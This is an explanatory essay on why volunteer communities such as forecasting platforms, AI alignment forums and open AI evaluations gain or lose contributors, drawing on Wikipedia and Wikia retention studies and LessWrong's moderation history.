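# Sustaining participation in volunteer forecasting and AI safety research communities

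## What the volunteers do and who relies on them

Forecasting platforms, alignment forums and open evaluations are online projects that depend on unpaid contributors. On a forecasting platform, members of the public put probabilities on future events, and the site combines their answers into a single number. An alignment forum is a public website where people post, discuss and vote on research about making AI systems safe; the two main ones are LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. An open evaluation is a public test of AI systems that outsiders help write, check, run or maintain. Governments and AI developers use what all three produce.

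Scholars call this way of working peer production, in which many people make voluntary, mostly small contributions to a shared good. Wikipedia is a famous example. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (Warncke-Wang, Ho and colleagues, 2023) starts from the premise that such a community must both attract newcomers and keep them. Volunteers leave when they change jobs, have children or get bored, and a project that doesn't replace them shrinks even if the remaining volunteers are happy.

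Researchers have studied sustained participation mostly on Wikipedia, in open-source software and on question-and-answer sites, and much less on forecasting platforms or alignment forums. Their findings apply to forecasting and AI safety communities to the extent that the volunteers do similar work.

### What a forecaster does

Metaculus is a public forecasting platform with thousands of forecasters. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, its staff write many of the questions, but any logged-in user can propose one. Moderators pick the best proposals and edit them until the wording specifies what will count as a yes. This can be difficult. For example, a question about when a fusion reactor would "reach ignition" failed because researchers define ignition in several ways.

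The forecaster reads the question, moves a slider to a probability, and can change it at any time until the question closes. By default, the site withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. To keep a forecast active on a question that stays open for a year, the forecaster has to return about every five weeks.

The site then keeps each person's latest number and takes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The general name for such a combined probability is a crowd forecast. Metaculus illustrates it with three people who stand at 80%, 60% and 20%, which makes the crowd forecast 60%. When the one in the middle withdraws, it falls to 50%, though nobody has changed their mind and nothing has happened in the world. (With three hundred forecasters, one departure would hardly show.)

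Once the outcome is known, an administrator resolves the question and the site scores the forecasts. If the facts stay unclear, or the question rests on a false assumption, the administrator voids it and no forecaster gets a score, however much work they put in.

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.64. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's site also compares each forecaster's Brier score with the crowd's, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Metaculus ranks its users with its own scoring methods, but it reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its crowd forecast on questions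 that resolved in 2021.

### What a forum author or moderator does

When a new author submits a post to LessWrong, a moderator reads it and decides whether to publish it. This is screening, which means checking contributions or contributors before the site accepts or shows them. Readers vote on published posts, and the votes add up to a score called karma, which affects how prominently a post appears. Votes from members with a lot of karma count for more. Commenters do some of the work that referees do for a journal, but they respond within hours and in public.

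Lightcone Infrastructure, the Californian non-profit that runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, reported in its appeal for donations for 2026 that the volume of new content had more than tripled, and that much of it broke the site's rules on AI-generated text. Staff rebuilt their moderation tools and cut processing time by about 40%. They still have to read the submissions, because some come from people who might become good contributors.

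The AI Alignment Forum is a smaller sister site of LessWrong with tighter limits on who can post, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, also carries a good deal of AI safety work among posts on global health and animal welfare. It long shared LessWrong's software, so authors on either site used much the same system of posts, votes and karma.

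### What a contributor to an open evaluation does

Here contributors write and submit test items. Each item is either a question with an answer that someone can check or a task with a program that marks the result. Reviewers look for wrong answer keys, wording that allows two answers, and items so easy that every model gets them right. The maintainers add the items that pass review to the set, test one model after another on it, and publish the scores. The set then needs upkeep, because users find errors in the items and new models need to be tested.

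Some contributions are as small as a vote. Chatbot Arena asks visitors to choose the better of two answers from unnamed models, then ranks the models by the votes. The UK Government Office for Science's planning document *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites this leaderboard as evidence that the leading systems are close in capability.

### Newcomers, core contributors and paid staff

A newcomer is someone making one of their first few contributions. Studies use different cut-offs, which matters when their findings seem to disagree. Core contributors are the small group who do a large share of the work, including upkeep such as moderating, reviewing and writing questions.

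Retention is the share of a group of contributors still active after a stated time. If 200 people join a site in January and 30 of them are active in July, six-month retention is 15%. Attrition is the rate at which active contributors stop for any reason. Burnout is the exhaustion, detachment and sense of ineffectiveness that follow from prolonged strain at work, paid or unpaid. Contributors can leave without burning out, as when a forecaster stops because a thesis is due, and a moderator who has burned out may stay in post for years.

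The sites don't pay most of their contributors, but they usually have employees. Metaculus has staff who write and resolve questions, pays a group of "Pro Forecasters" for certain projects, and offers cash prizes in its tournaments. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, spends most of its money on staff salaries. LessWrong and its other projects, excluding its conference venue, used about $1.7 million of donations in 2025. Eli Rose, a grantmaker who had worked on earlier grants to Lightcone, thought extra money might achieve less at LessWrong than at many other organisations because it is a platform "where most contributions come from users".

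Many people who post on alignment forums are unpaid only in the sense that the forum doesn't pay them. They have jobs at AI companies or research institutes, and they post about work they did there.

Volunteers can also become employees. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a crowd-forecasting programme at the American research institute RAND, named 50 of its top performers "Pro Forecasters" in 2024 and hired six of them to work with its analysts. This is good for the six, but it is also one way a volunteer pool can lose its best people.

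### Who uses the results

The clearest official use of crowd forecasts comes from Virginia. The Virginia Department of Health's page *Foresight & Analytics* describes Keep Virginia Safe, a twelve-month tournament that the department launched with Metaculus in April 2021 to forecast the course and effects of COVID-19 in the state. Two shorter tournaments followed to support the epidemic models that the University of Virginia's Biocomplexity Institute was running for the state. A second large tournament, in January 2023, included other public health threats and put more emphasis on operations, preparedness and planning.

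This work cost the state little. A press release from the Virginia Department of Health (2021) invited the public to take part and announced a starting prize pool of $1,000 for all the winners to share.

When Metaculus announced the winners of the first tournament, it told its forecasters that their predictions had gone into the department's planning sessions and reached the Governor's office. This is Metaculus's account of its own product. The department confirms the partnership and its purpose, which is better evidence than most platforms can show. But it credits the university's models with the decision to pause alternative care facilities early in the pandemic, and it names no decision that depended on the crowd forecasts.

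The record at the federal level is mixed. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) reports that the RAND Forecasting Initiative collected 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions during the year. Some questions were for RAND's own researchers, on subjects such as Russian disinformation in Germany and Chinese chip-making tools. Others were for an unnamed US government body that wanted probabilities for security crises around the world. This account also comes from the programme's operator, and the programme has since closed.

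The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, is franker about the obstacles. Its memo *Collaborative Intelligence* urges US intelligence agencies to take up crowd forecasting again. The group therefore had good reason to play up past successes, but it writes that attempts to bring forecasting training and probabilities into intelligence analysis "have fallen flat", largely because of internal politics.

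The best evidence that people rely on forum writing comes from a government paper's references, which are independent of the claims the sites' operators make about themselves. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which Britain's Government Office for Science prepared in 2023 after consulting more than 50 experts, cites three posts on the AI Alignment Forum, one on LessWrong and one Metaculus question. Two of the Alignment Forum posts support a passage on quantitative predictions about AI, and the LessWrong post is among the sources for a list of ways AI could cause catastrophe. The Metaculus question supports the remark that forecasts on prediction platforms put artificial general intelligence much sooner than many surveys of experts do.

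It does not show deep reliance either. In the same passage the paper calls quantitative forecasting "a limited tool", and the document carries a notice that it is not a statement of government policy. One of the Alignment Forum posts, on how fast AI might take off, was not volunteer work. Tom Davidson wrote it while he was a salaried researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and it reached officials through the forum.

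The Government Office for Science reported in 2026 that departments across government had used the scenarios it developed in 2023, and it then published a new set. The references for the new set do not include LessWrong or Metaculus, and are mainly to AI companies and research organisations with paid staff, such as Epoch AI and METR. One changed reference list is weak evidence of a trend, but it is a reason not to assume that the earlier citations will continue. The forums still appear in references elsewhere. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists Ajeya Cotra's well-known draft report on AI timelines at its LessWrong address.

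Lightcone Infrastructure made much larger claims while asking for donations. It said that ideas from LessWrong had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, and that the US vice president had read *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Lightcone built the website for *AI 2027*, but the scenario was not a forum post and was mainly the work of a separate team. Lightcone also quoted one outside source, Matt Clifford, who helped prepare the British government's 2023 summit on AI safety. Clifford was struck that officials and researchers in China used categories of AI risk similar to those in a LessWrong or EA Forum post, but he did not know how much of the resemblance was causal.

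Officials have read forum posts and commissioned crowd forecasts. Nobody has shown how much worse their decisions would have been without either, so it is hard to say how much losing the volunteers would matter.

### How the size of the core changes

The number of core contributors depends on three quantities: how many newcomers arrive each month, what share of them go on to become core contributors, and what share of the existing core leaves each month. The core holds steady when arrivals match departures. Arrivals are newcomers times the share who become core; departures are the core times the exit rate. Setting the two equal gives

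core size = newcomers per month × share who become core ÷ monthly exit rate.

In an example with invented figures, a site gets 200 newcomers a month, 2% of them become core contributors, and 4% of the core leaves each month. Four people join the core each month, and it settles at 200 × 0.02 ÷ 0.04 = 100 people. A 4% exit rate also means that core members stay 25 months on average, and four arrivals a month × 25 months gives the same 100.

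If the share who become core halves to 1%, the core settles at 50. If the exit rate doubles to 8%, it also settles at 50. Anyone who looks only at the end state cannot tell which of the two happened. The paths there differ, though:

| Change to a core of 100 | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who become core halves, 2% to 1% | 89 | 81 | 69 | 50 |
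| Exit rate doubles, 4% to 8% | 80 | 68 | 57 | 50 |
| Nobody new joins the core | 78 | 61 | 38 | 0 |

If 4% of the core leaves each month and nobody replaces them, half are still there after about 17 months (0.96^17 ≈ 0.5). If the share of people who become core halves instead, the site loses 11 of every 100 core members in six months, which its managers could easily attribute to a quiet season. A recruitment failure may therefore be two years old by the time the loss is obvious.

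The formula makes three important simplifications. It gives every core contributor the same chance of leaving each month, although someone in their second month is probably more likely to leave than someone in their sixth year. It treats the three quantities as independent, but each departure leaves more upkeep for those who remain and may raise the exit rate. It also counts people rather than output, and a core of 50 could produce well over or well under half of what 100 did.

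There are four main explanations for why a core shrinks. The first is that established members and their tools turn newcomers away, so fewer become core contributors. The second is that standards slip, and people who care about quality stop finding the community worth their time. The third is that too few people do the upkeep, and they burn out or quit. The fourth is that AI answers the questions that used to bring people in, while employers hire the people who were good at answering them.

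## The view that communities shrink because they turn newcomers away

On this view, people keep arriving, many of them well-meaning, but the community's defences against bad contributions drive them away. The best-known case for this view is a study of English Wikipedia, *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, in which Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) tried to explain why the number of active editors had been falling since 2007.

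### From rapid growth to rules that newcomers can't change

Wikipedia's active editors, meaning registered editors who make at least five edits in a month, grew from hundreds in 2001 to thousands in 2004 and 56,400 in March 2007. The site publishes edits before other editors check them, so growth meant more checking. Editors were also under growing pressure to be strict. After a libel scandal over a false biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler, they tightened the rules on articles about living people. In 2006 Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales urged them to shift their attention from quantity to quality.

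Editors coped by building software. The first anti-vandalism bot appeared in 2006, after a coordinated group had vandalized pages across the encyclopedia. By 2012 a later bot, ClueBot NG, was undoing more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, half of them within five seconds. Bots catch only crude damage, so volunteers used other tools for the rest. Twinkle lets an editor remove someone's recent changes to an article and send a prewritten warning. Huggle lines up suspect edits and lets its user approve or undo each with one click. By mid-2008 three quarters of new users got their first message through a tool.

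Wikipedia's anti-vandalism tools worked well against vandals, but they also led to the rejection of edits from people who were trying to help. An editor can rewrite a clumsy but useful paragraph, whereas Huggle offers a choice between accepting and rejecting it. Halfaker and colleagues suspected that because of such tools, editors were removing many contributions they would once have rewritten. The share of well-meaning newcomers who had an edit undone in their first session rose from 6.1% in early 2006 to 18.2% a year later. Over the same year, the share who were still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%, and it did not recover.

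Wikipedia has a custom for softening such rejections. When someone undoes an editor's change (a "revert"), the two discuss it on the article's talk page. The researchers counted how often the reverting editor replied when a newcomer wrote there after a revert. In 2010, editors who reverted by hand replied 56% of the time, down from 67% in 2005. Twinkle users averaged 53% and Huggle users 7%. Another 918 newcomers tried to start a discussion with a bot, and none of the main bots could answer.

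A newcomer who thought the rules unreasonable had little chance of changing them. Wikipedians accepted 27 of 217 proposals for new policies and guidelines in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006. By 2011 there were only 16 proposals. Editors also became more likely to revert changes to existing rule pages, especially changes by newer editors. Newer editors turned to writing "essays", Wikipedia's term for advice that nobody has to follow.

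The Community Data Science Collective's research plan *Wikia rises and declines*, written before the group repeated the study, describes a worst case in which each influx of newcomers prompts stricter rules. Nobody relaxes the rules in quiet periods, so they accumulate until hardly any newcomer gets through. The plan also allows for a milder outcome, in which the rules and the population settle at a level the community can sustain.

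### How the study told good newcomers from vandals

A rising rejection rate could mean that the quality of newcomers had fallen. To check this, Halfaker and colleagues drew 100 new editors at random from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Five raters, two researchers and three Wikipedians, judged each person on the edits in their first session, which ended when an hour passed without an edit. The software hid the dates so that raters could not judge early editors more leniently.

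The raters sorted newcomers into four categories: vandals, people doing damage for fun, people trying to help but not succeeding, and people whose edits were valuable. They agreed rather poorly on the exact category, but much better on whether a newcomer belonged in the first two or the last two. On a batch of 100 newcomers that all five raters rated, 93.6% of the ratings matched the group's on this broader distinction. The researchers therefore merged the last two categories and called these people "desirable newcomers".

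The share of desirable newcomers fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, then stayed roughly level while retention halved. The fall came about a year before the number of active editors peaked.

The researchers then estimated how several things that happened to newcomers were associated with "survival", defined as making an edit between two and six months after the first session. They held constant the year the person joined and the number of edits in the first session, a rough measure of keenness. They ran the model once on 100,000 newcomers of all kinds and once on the 1,708 desirable ones. The table shows their estimates converted to multipliers on the odds of survival (the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving).

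| What happened to the newcomer | All newcomers | Desirable newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reverted an edit from the first session | × 0.51 | × 0.61 |
| Someone deleted the article the newcomer had worked on | × 0.23 | × 0.45 |
| The revert came through a tool (on top of the first row) | × 0.51 | × 0.12 |
| Another editor sent a message within two months | × 1.72 | × 1.97 |

A desirable newcomer who would otherwise have a 20% chance of staying has about a 13% chance when someone reverts their edit by hand, and about a 10% chance when their article is deleted.

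The estimated effect of the tools on desirable newcomers is large but very imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no further effect to near-certain departure. The estimate for all newcomers is much more precise, but that group includes vandals, whom the tools are meant to discourage.

The message row needs care for a different reason. Newcomers who got a message were more likely to stay, even though many of the messages were warnings. This is probably because people who keep editing for several weeks give other editors more occasions to write to them. If so, part of the association exists because staying led to messages. The other rows may have similar problems.

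### How much of the fall reverts can explain

Simple arithmetic on the published percentages shows that the rise in reverts can't be the whole cause of the fall in surviving newcomers, even though the two trends match closely in time.

The increase in reverts can account for at most 3.3 of the 13.9 percentage points by which the survival rate of desirable newcomers fell in the year from early 2006. This upper bound assumes that no reverted newcomer ever came back. In early 2006, 93.9% of desirable newcomers escaped a revert in their first session and 25.6% of all desirable newcomers survived, so the survival rate among those who escaped would have been 27.3%. A year later, 81.8% escaped. At the same survival rate, 22.3% of all desirable newcomers would have stayed, but only 11.7% did. Using the multiplier of 0.61 from the table instead of assuming total loss, the increase in reverts accounts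 for about one point.

The 6.1% and 18.2% don't include deleted articles, rejections after the first session, or warnings and unanswered questions that discouraged people without any revert. Counting these would add something, and they all fit the general idea that Wikipedia became an unwelcoming place. But in the model, later newcomers were less likely to survive even when nobody had rejected their work, which suggests that something else was also going on. Halfaker and colleagues acknowledged these independent effects and claimed only that Wikipedia's reaction to its growth had caused the decline "at least in part".

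The percentages also come from small numbers. Each half-year's sample had 100 people, about 80 of them desirable, and the number of desirable newcomers who survived fell from about 20 to about 9. Chance would not usually produce a drop that large, and survival stayed low in later half-years, but the true drop could be a good deal smaller or larger than 14 points.

A shortage of easy work may explain the remainder. The articles newcomers typically edited were four times as long by 2009 as in 2004, and edits to longer articles were more likely to be rejected. The researchers doubted that Wikipedia needed fewer people, because only 0.362% of its articles had earned its "good" rating. That supports the need for editors but doesn't settle whether newcomers could find anything to do, since bringing a long, mediocre article up to standard is much harder than starting a short one about a town that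 has no article.

### The same tests on 769 other wikis

Everything so far comes from one very odd website. TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill repeated as much of the analysis as they could on Wikia (now Fandom), a service where anyone can start a wiki, in *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects* (2018). Most of the wikis cover subjects like video games and television series, though some hold collaborative fiction. The sample included 769 wikis, according to Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018), a summary by the same researchers.

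Their results supported most of the claims they could test. The average wiki gained active contributors for three or four years and then lost them. As wikis aged, a smaller share of newcomers stayed and a larger share had their edits reverted. Newcomers with a reverted edit were less likely to stay, and the association was very close in size to the one on Wikipedia, where a revert halved the odds of staying.

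The findings on rules also held up. Figures from the Community Data Science Collective, based on about 700,000 edits to the pages where wikis usually keep their rules, imply that each extra year of membership cut an editor's odds of being reverted there by about 36%, while each extra year of the wiki's age roughly doubled those odds. Some wikis also use these pages for other things, which makes the measure less precise. Neither study tested whether hardened rules make newcomers leave. That effect is plausible but unmeasured, and it probably matters more for someone in their second year than for someone making a first edit.

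Several parts of the Wikipedia study could not be repeated on Wikia. Wikia's data did not include deleted pages. Bots had reverted too few newcomers to support any conclusion about bot reverts, and one-click tools like Huggle were either very rare or left no trace. The researchers also did not sort good newcomers from bad, since many of the wikis were in languages they could not read or on subjects they did not know. They relied instead on the Wikipedia results being much the same with and without the vandals, and on signs that vandalism was less common on Wikia.

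The smaller wikis make it hard to blame the decline on outside events. English Wikipedia's decline coincided with the spread of Facebook and smartphones, either of which could have drawn volunteers away. But the Wikia communities started in different years and declined at similar ages, so neither a single event in 2007 nor Wikipedia's particular culture can explain the pattern. When TeBlunthuis and colleagues gave every wiki equal weight, so that the largest no longer dominated, the associations looked if anything stronger in the smaller and less active ones. That matters for forecasting platforms and alignment forums, which are closer in size to a fan wiki than to Wikipedia.

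The same result also weakens the part of the original account about automated tools, because these wikis rose and declined with almost no bots. Such tools may have made Wikipedia's decline worse, but a community can evidently rise and decline without them.

The sample is another reason for caution. The researchers took the top 1% of Wikia's wikis by number of contributors. These wikis had all grown a great deal at some point, and few communities stay at their peak, so the sample would show some rise and fall whatever the cause. This doesn't affect the finding about individual newcomers. The timing is also ambiguous. Rejection rates on the average wiki rose in the first year, stayed flat, and rose again in the fourth, when the number of active editors tended to fall. Rejection could have caused the fall, or veterans could have had fewer new pages to write and so more time to police the old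 ones.

Similar curves appear elsewhere. The Signpost (2020), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, described falling contributor numbers in most of the encyclopedia's large language editions. The University of Washington's *The Challenge of Peer-Produced Websites*, a profile of Benjamin Mako Hill's research, puts the turning point for successful sites at five to seven years, measured by new content rather than number of contributors. Hill and his co-authors don't think anyone, including themselves, has satisfactorily explained the pattern.

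### Would the rejected newcomers have left anyway?

Most people who try editing Wikipedia stop almost at once, whether or not their edits are reverted. If less committed newcomers also make more careless edits, then people whose edits are reverted will leave more often, even if being reverted has no effect on anyone. This would be a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who is in them rather than how they were treated.

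The best evidence for this comes from *Wikipedians Are Born, Not Made* (Panciera, Halfaker and Terveen, 2009), which compared Wikipedia's heavy editors with everyone else and found that the heavy editors did more work from their first day. They began intensely, eased off a little and then remained fairly active for as long as they stayed. If commitment is mostly fixed on arrival, reverting a newcomer's edit reduces it much less than the first view assumes.

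Aaron Halfaker worked on both papers, and the later one contains a partial reply. It restricts the analysis to desirable newcomers, which removes the vandals and jokers, the most obvious group to be both rejected and gone within a day. It also controls for the number of edits in the first session, which removes some of the difference in keenness that Panciera and colleagues found between heavy editors and the rest. After both steps, newcomers whose edits were reverted still had about 40% lower odds of staying.

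The reply has two weaknesses. First, "desirable" covers both people who made valuable edits and people who tried and failed, and the second group had more of its work rejected. People who tried and failed may well give up even without Huggle. Second, the raters judged people's edits, not whether they planned to stay. As Wikipedia became famous, it may have attracted more people who fixed one error competently and never meant to return. A rater who could not see the date would have marked such a person as desirable in 2007 just as in 2004, so the steady quality of newcomers' edits does not prove that newcomers remained as committed as before.

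"Wikipedians Are Born, Not Made" is weaker evidence against this view than its title suggests. Panciera and colleagues looked back from people who had already become heavy editors, so an equally energetic newcomer who was put off by a revert on the first day would be counted among the less active editors. A revert could also cut short a newcomer's first day of work, so part of the early difference between the two groups may result from how they were received. And if committed editors are rare and arrive already committed, a site can't train replacements for those it loses. Wrongly rejecting one would then do more harm than it would if anyone could grow into the role.

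Rejection may drive away some people who would have stayed, or it may mostly fall on people who were already likely to leave. The records fit both explanations about equally well. TeBlunthuis and colleagues warned readers against drawing causal conclusions, and a larger sample of the same kind would not help. Experiments that randomly give some newcomers better treatment can distinguish these explanations, because the treatment then does not depend on how likely someone was to leave.

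### Wikipedia's editors in 2025 and 2026

The decline levelled off. About two and a half years after the 2007 peak, ITPro's *Wikipedia says editor numbers are 'stable'* reported Wikimedia's own figures. The number of active editors had peaked at 54,510, slightly below the researchers' count, then fallen roughly 27% to about 40,000, where it had stayed for a year and a half.

Recent figures show different trends, partly because they count different things. *Wikipedia at 25*, a Pew Research Center analysis (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026), reports that as of December 2025 more than 600,000 people had made at least one edit to some edition of Wikipedia in the previous 30 days. English Wikipedia had 45% of them, or about 270,000. That is about five times the 2007 figure, but the community has not necessarily grown fivefold, because the 2007 figure counted only people who had made at least five edits.

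Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate Contributor metrics growth in Wikidata (and Commons)* (2025), an entry in the Wikimedia developers' task tracker, records a 20% fall in new active editors between 2019 and 2024, apparently across all Wikimedia projects. Slight growth followed in May, June and July 2025. In June 2026 The Signpost (2026) reported that English Wikipedia had reached a milestone in its number of highly active editors. None of these figures uses the five-edits-a-month count that peaked in 2007, so they don't show where that count stands now.

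The most pessimistic reading is in *Wikipedia at 25* (2026), a personal essay by Christophe Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board. Henner pointed out that new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 a month in 2025, while the number of edits rose by 37%. He concluded that a shrinking group is doing more and more of the work. The rise in edits is weak support for this, since bots made nearly 40% of Wikipedia's edits in 2024, but the 36% drop in registrations is harder to dismiss.

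The 2012 study found that well-meaning people were still joining Wikipedia in good numbers and then leaving. Henner's figures are evidence of a different problem, which is that fewer people join in the first place. He links this to falling readership, since many editors began as readers who spotted a mistake. If he is right, treating newcomers more kindly would help Wikipedia less now than it would have in 2007, because there are fewer of them.

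### Rejection on a forecasting platform or in an evaluation project

On Wikipedia, newcomers are rejected when another editor removes what they wrote. LessWrong does much the same when it refuses to publish a new author's first post. On a forecasting platform, the nearest equivalent is a moderator declining a proposed question. Veterans can't remove a newcomer's forecast, which goes into the crowd forecast along with everyone else's.

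A newcomer can get a poor public score. Unlike a revert, which reflects another member's opinion, the score depends on events and may arrive months after the work. It also depends heavily on luck at first. Suppose a newcomer forecasts 80% on five unrelated questions, and each event does have an 80% chance of happening. If two of the five fail to happen, the Brier score is (3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 5 = 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time. The chance of two or more failures in five is 26%, so about a quarter of such newcomers would score worse than 0.25 despite being good forecasters. After 50 such questions, the chance falls below 1%. A site that shows scores after only a few questions therefore turns away good forecasters at random, to the extent that poor scores discourage them.

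Leaderboards can discourage even newcomers who have no bad luck. If a ranking adds up points from every question a person has ever answered, a veteran who has averaged 10 points on 500 questions has 5,000 points. A newcomer who averages 20 points needs 250 questions to catch up, and more if the veteran keeps answering. Ranking people by average performance, or within a single season, removes this handicap.

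It is an open question whether scores and rankings drive forecasters away as reverts seem to drive away editors. Some people enjoy being scored, and may have joined for that reason. To test this, a platform would have to do roughly what Halfaker and colleagues did. It would measure newcomers' skill separately from their early luck, for instance by comparing their forecasts with the crowd's at the time, and then check whether unlucky newcomers left sooner than equally skilled lucky ones. Luck helps such a test because it makes scores vary more or less at random among equally skilled forecasters, and the Wikipedia records lack this random variation.

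In an evaluation project, rejection means that reviewers refuse a test item. This is more like deleting a newcomer's Wikipedia article than reverting an edit, because the contributor loses a whole piece of work that may have taken days. On Wikipedia, deletions were associated with larger losses of newcomers than reverts were. Reviewers can often send a faulty item back for repair, but as models improve, more sound items will be rejected for being too easy. The rejection rate can therefore rise every year even if reviewers remain just as friendly and careful.

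## The view that strict standards keep a forum worth joining

The second explanation is that communities shrink because their standards are too loose. On this view, weak posts waste readers' time, the best authors get fed up and leave, and a forum that refuses nobody soon has little to attract newcomers either. Such a forum should be stricter about what it accepts, whereas a community that shrinks because it turns newcomers away should turn away as few as possible.

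Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started LessWrong, made this case on the site in its first year. *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* (Yudkowsky, 2009) opens with the claim that "good online communities die primarily by refusing to defend themselves".

### How weak posts could empty a forum

The argument is that readers have limited time and visit a forum because what they find there is usually worth it. One person posting foolish things does little harm unless they post a great deal, or write just well enough that others feel obliged to correct them and the corrections take over the conversation too. Nobody has to stay in an online community, and Yudkowsky expected those with the highest standards and the best alternatives to leave first. Members who have invested years in the site stay longer, but the forum now has less to attract new people, those who do join are weaker contributors, and the quality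 of discussion drops again.

The argument depends heavily on who leaves first. Take a forum with invented figures, where three groups of authors each write 20 good posts a week. The first group will stay only if at least 60% of all posts are good, the second wants 50%, and the third wants 40%. With 40 weak posts a week, exactly 60% are good and everyone stays. With 45, the forum unravels:

| Groups still posting | Good posts | Weak posts | Share that are good | Who leaves next |
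|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 60 | 45 | 57% | The group that wants 60% |
| Two | 40 | 45 | 47% | The group that wants 50% |
| One | 20 | 45 | 31% | The group that wants 40% |

Five extra weak posts a week caused this forum to lose all 60 of its good ones. If the members least tolerant of weak posts had only been readers, their departure would not have changed the mix of posts, and the losses would have stopped there. This result therefore depends on the assumption that the people who write the good posts are also the least tolerant of weak ones. That seems likely, since both traits come from caring about quality.

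Yudkowsky thought moderators usually act too late because they dislike wielding power over equals, and because many have picked up a strong aversion to censorship from universities, which can do without it because fees, exams and grades already keep people out. His main remedy was for readers to downvote comments that seemed poor, even if they worried about their own bias. He guessed that they would be right at least nine times in ten. He gave no figures and relied on his memory of communities he had seen decay, including the early discussion network Usenet.

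This view and the first one can both be true of the same forum. Screening lowers the share of newcomers who become core contributors, and if Yudkowsky is right, it also lowers the rate at which core contributors leave. In the earlier example of a core of 100, 2% of newcomers joined the core and 4% of the core left each month. If stricter screening cuts the 2% to 1.5%, the exit rate has to fall to 3% to keep the core at 100, and the core grows if the rate falls further.

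### LessWrong's decline and relaunch

LessWrong also declined, from a peak of activity in 2011–13 to its lowest point in 2016–17, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*. *A Brief History of LessWrong* records that some people declared the site dead. In 2017 a team led by Oliver Habryka took it over and relaunched it on new software, and activity recovered.

Some members blamed the decline on newcomers who wanted to debate philosophy without having read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on which the site was built. This is the mechanism Yudkowsky described, and it may well have contributed. But around 2013 Yudkowsky turned to writing fan fiction, and Scott Alexander, another of the site's most popular authors, started his own blog. A forum that loses two such authors will probably decline however it handles weak posts. LessWrong also had almost no protection against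 people who created thousands of accounts to downvote those they disliked.

One complaint was that the site was too strict. Members had reportedly become so critical that little new material appeared, and some responded to the shortage by proposing to be even harsher.

The relaunch didn't settle which of these was right, because the new team changed many things at once. LessWrong's plan, *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* (2017), promised better defences against spam, trolls and "noobs". It also proposed a large group of trusted users who could hide comments and pause heated threads, because the old site's few moderators had tended to burn out. But much of the plan was about winning authors back. The team thought writers like Alexander wanted independence, so it offered to let them moderate the discussions under their own posts and automatically republish their blogs on the site. The site also had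 full-time developers for the first time. The recovery is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, but one would also expect a neglected website to recover after people were hired to fix it.

The team interviewed many old users before the relaunch and found that the great majority of top contributors had spent at least three months reading the site's core material before doing anything else. If that is typical, the people a forum most needs are unusually patient, and a demanding entry check may deter them less than it would the average newcomer.

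### How LessWrong screens new authors

The LessWrong moderators who check newcomers' first posts and comments spend a few minutes on each. They have compared a first post to a job application or admissions essay, and say it should state its main point in the opening lines, though an established author can take longer.

People who get through still face rate limits, which cap how often someone can post or comment. In 2023, after traffic had doubled in a year and many new users had arrived to talk about AI, the moderators considered a default limit of one comment a day and one post a week, which they would loosen for people whose work readers upvoted. When moderators can't tell whether a submission is good enough, they sometimes let it in because the limits restrict how much a weak contributor can post.

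In 2023, LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* described two ways the moderators could handle submissions that clearly fell short. They could publish a weak post and let readers vote it down, as Yudkowsky had recommended, or refuse it. Voting depends less on the moderators' judgment, but many people have to read a bad post to vote it down, and it may still turn up in lists and search results. Refusal spares readers but happens out of sight, so nobody can catch the moderators' mistakes. The moderators decided to refuse such posts but display them on a separate public page, usually with the reason.

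When moderators reject a submission, they choose from a list of standard reasons and often add a note of their own. The reasons include that a submission about AI is too elementary, or that the author ignored earlier discussion of the topic, failed to explain the point of a long piece, or reasoned in a way the moderator couldn't follow. Authors who disagree with a rejection can write to the staff, raise it in a monthly open thread, or publish a post about it.

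LessWrong also argued that the new system was easier on newcomers, because quick feedback from one moderator hurts less than downvotes from a crowd. This may be true for a short comment, but having an essay refused after a week's work is probably as discouraging as having a whole article deleted on Wikipedia. The moderators seem to have recognised this problem, since they advised people to start with something short.

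### What a long post used to show

AI-written text made all of this harder, because a post's length is no longer good evidence of the effort behind it. Suppose an author working without AI writes 500 words an hour and a reader reads 250 a minute. A 2,000-word post then takes four hours to write and eight minutes to read, or 30 minutes of writing for each minute of reading. Although that effort never guaranteed quality, few people spend four hours on something they have hardly thought about, so a long, fluent post from a stranger used to be worth a look.

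A language model can write a fluent 2,000-word post in about a minute. The post still takes eight minutes to read, and the reader may now be the only person who has spent any real time on it. A careless newcomer can also submit more text in an afternoon than the moderators can read in a week.

LessWrong published rules on AI-written text in March 2025, when it was receiving four or five AI-written posts a day. First-time authors could not use AI-written text. Established users could use AI help if they added significant value, vouched for the result and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. They could also put unedited AI text in a labelled section that was collapsed by default.

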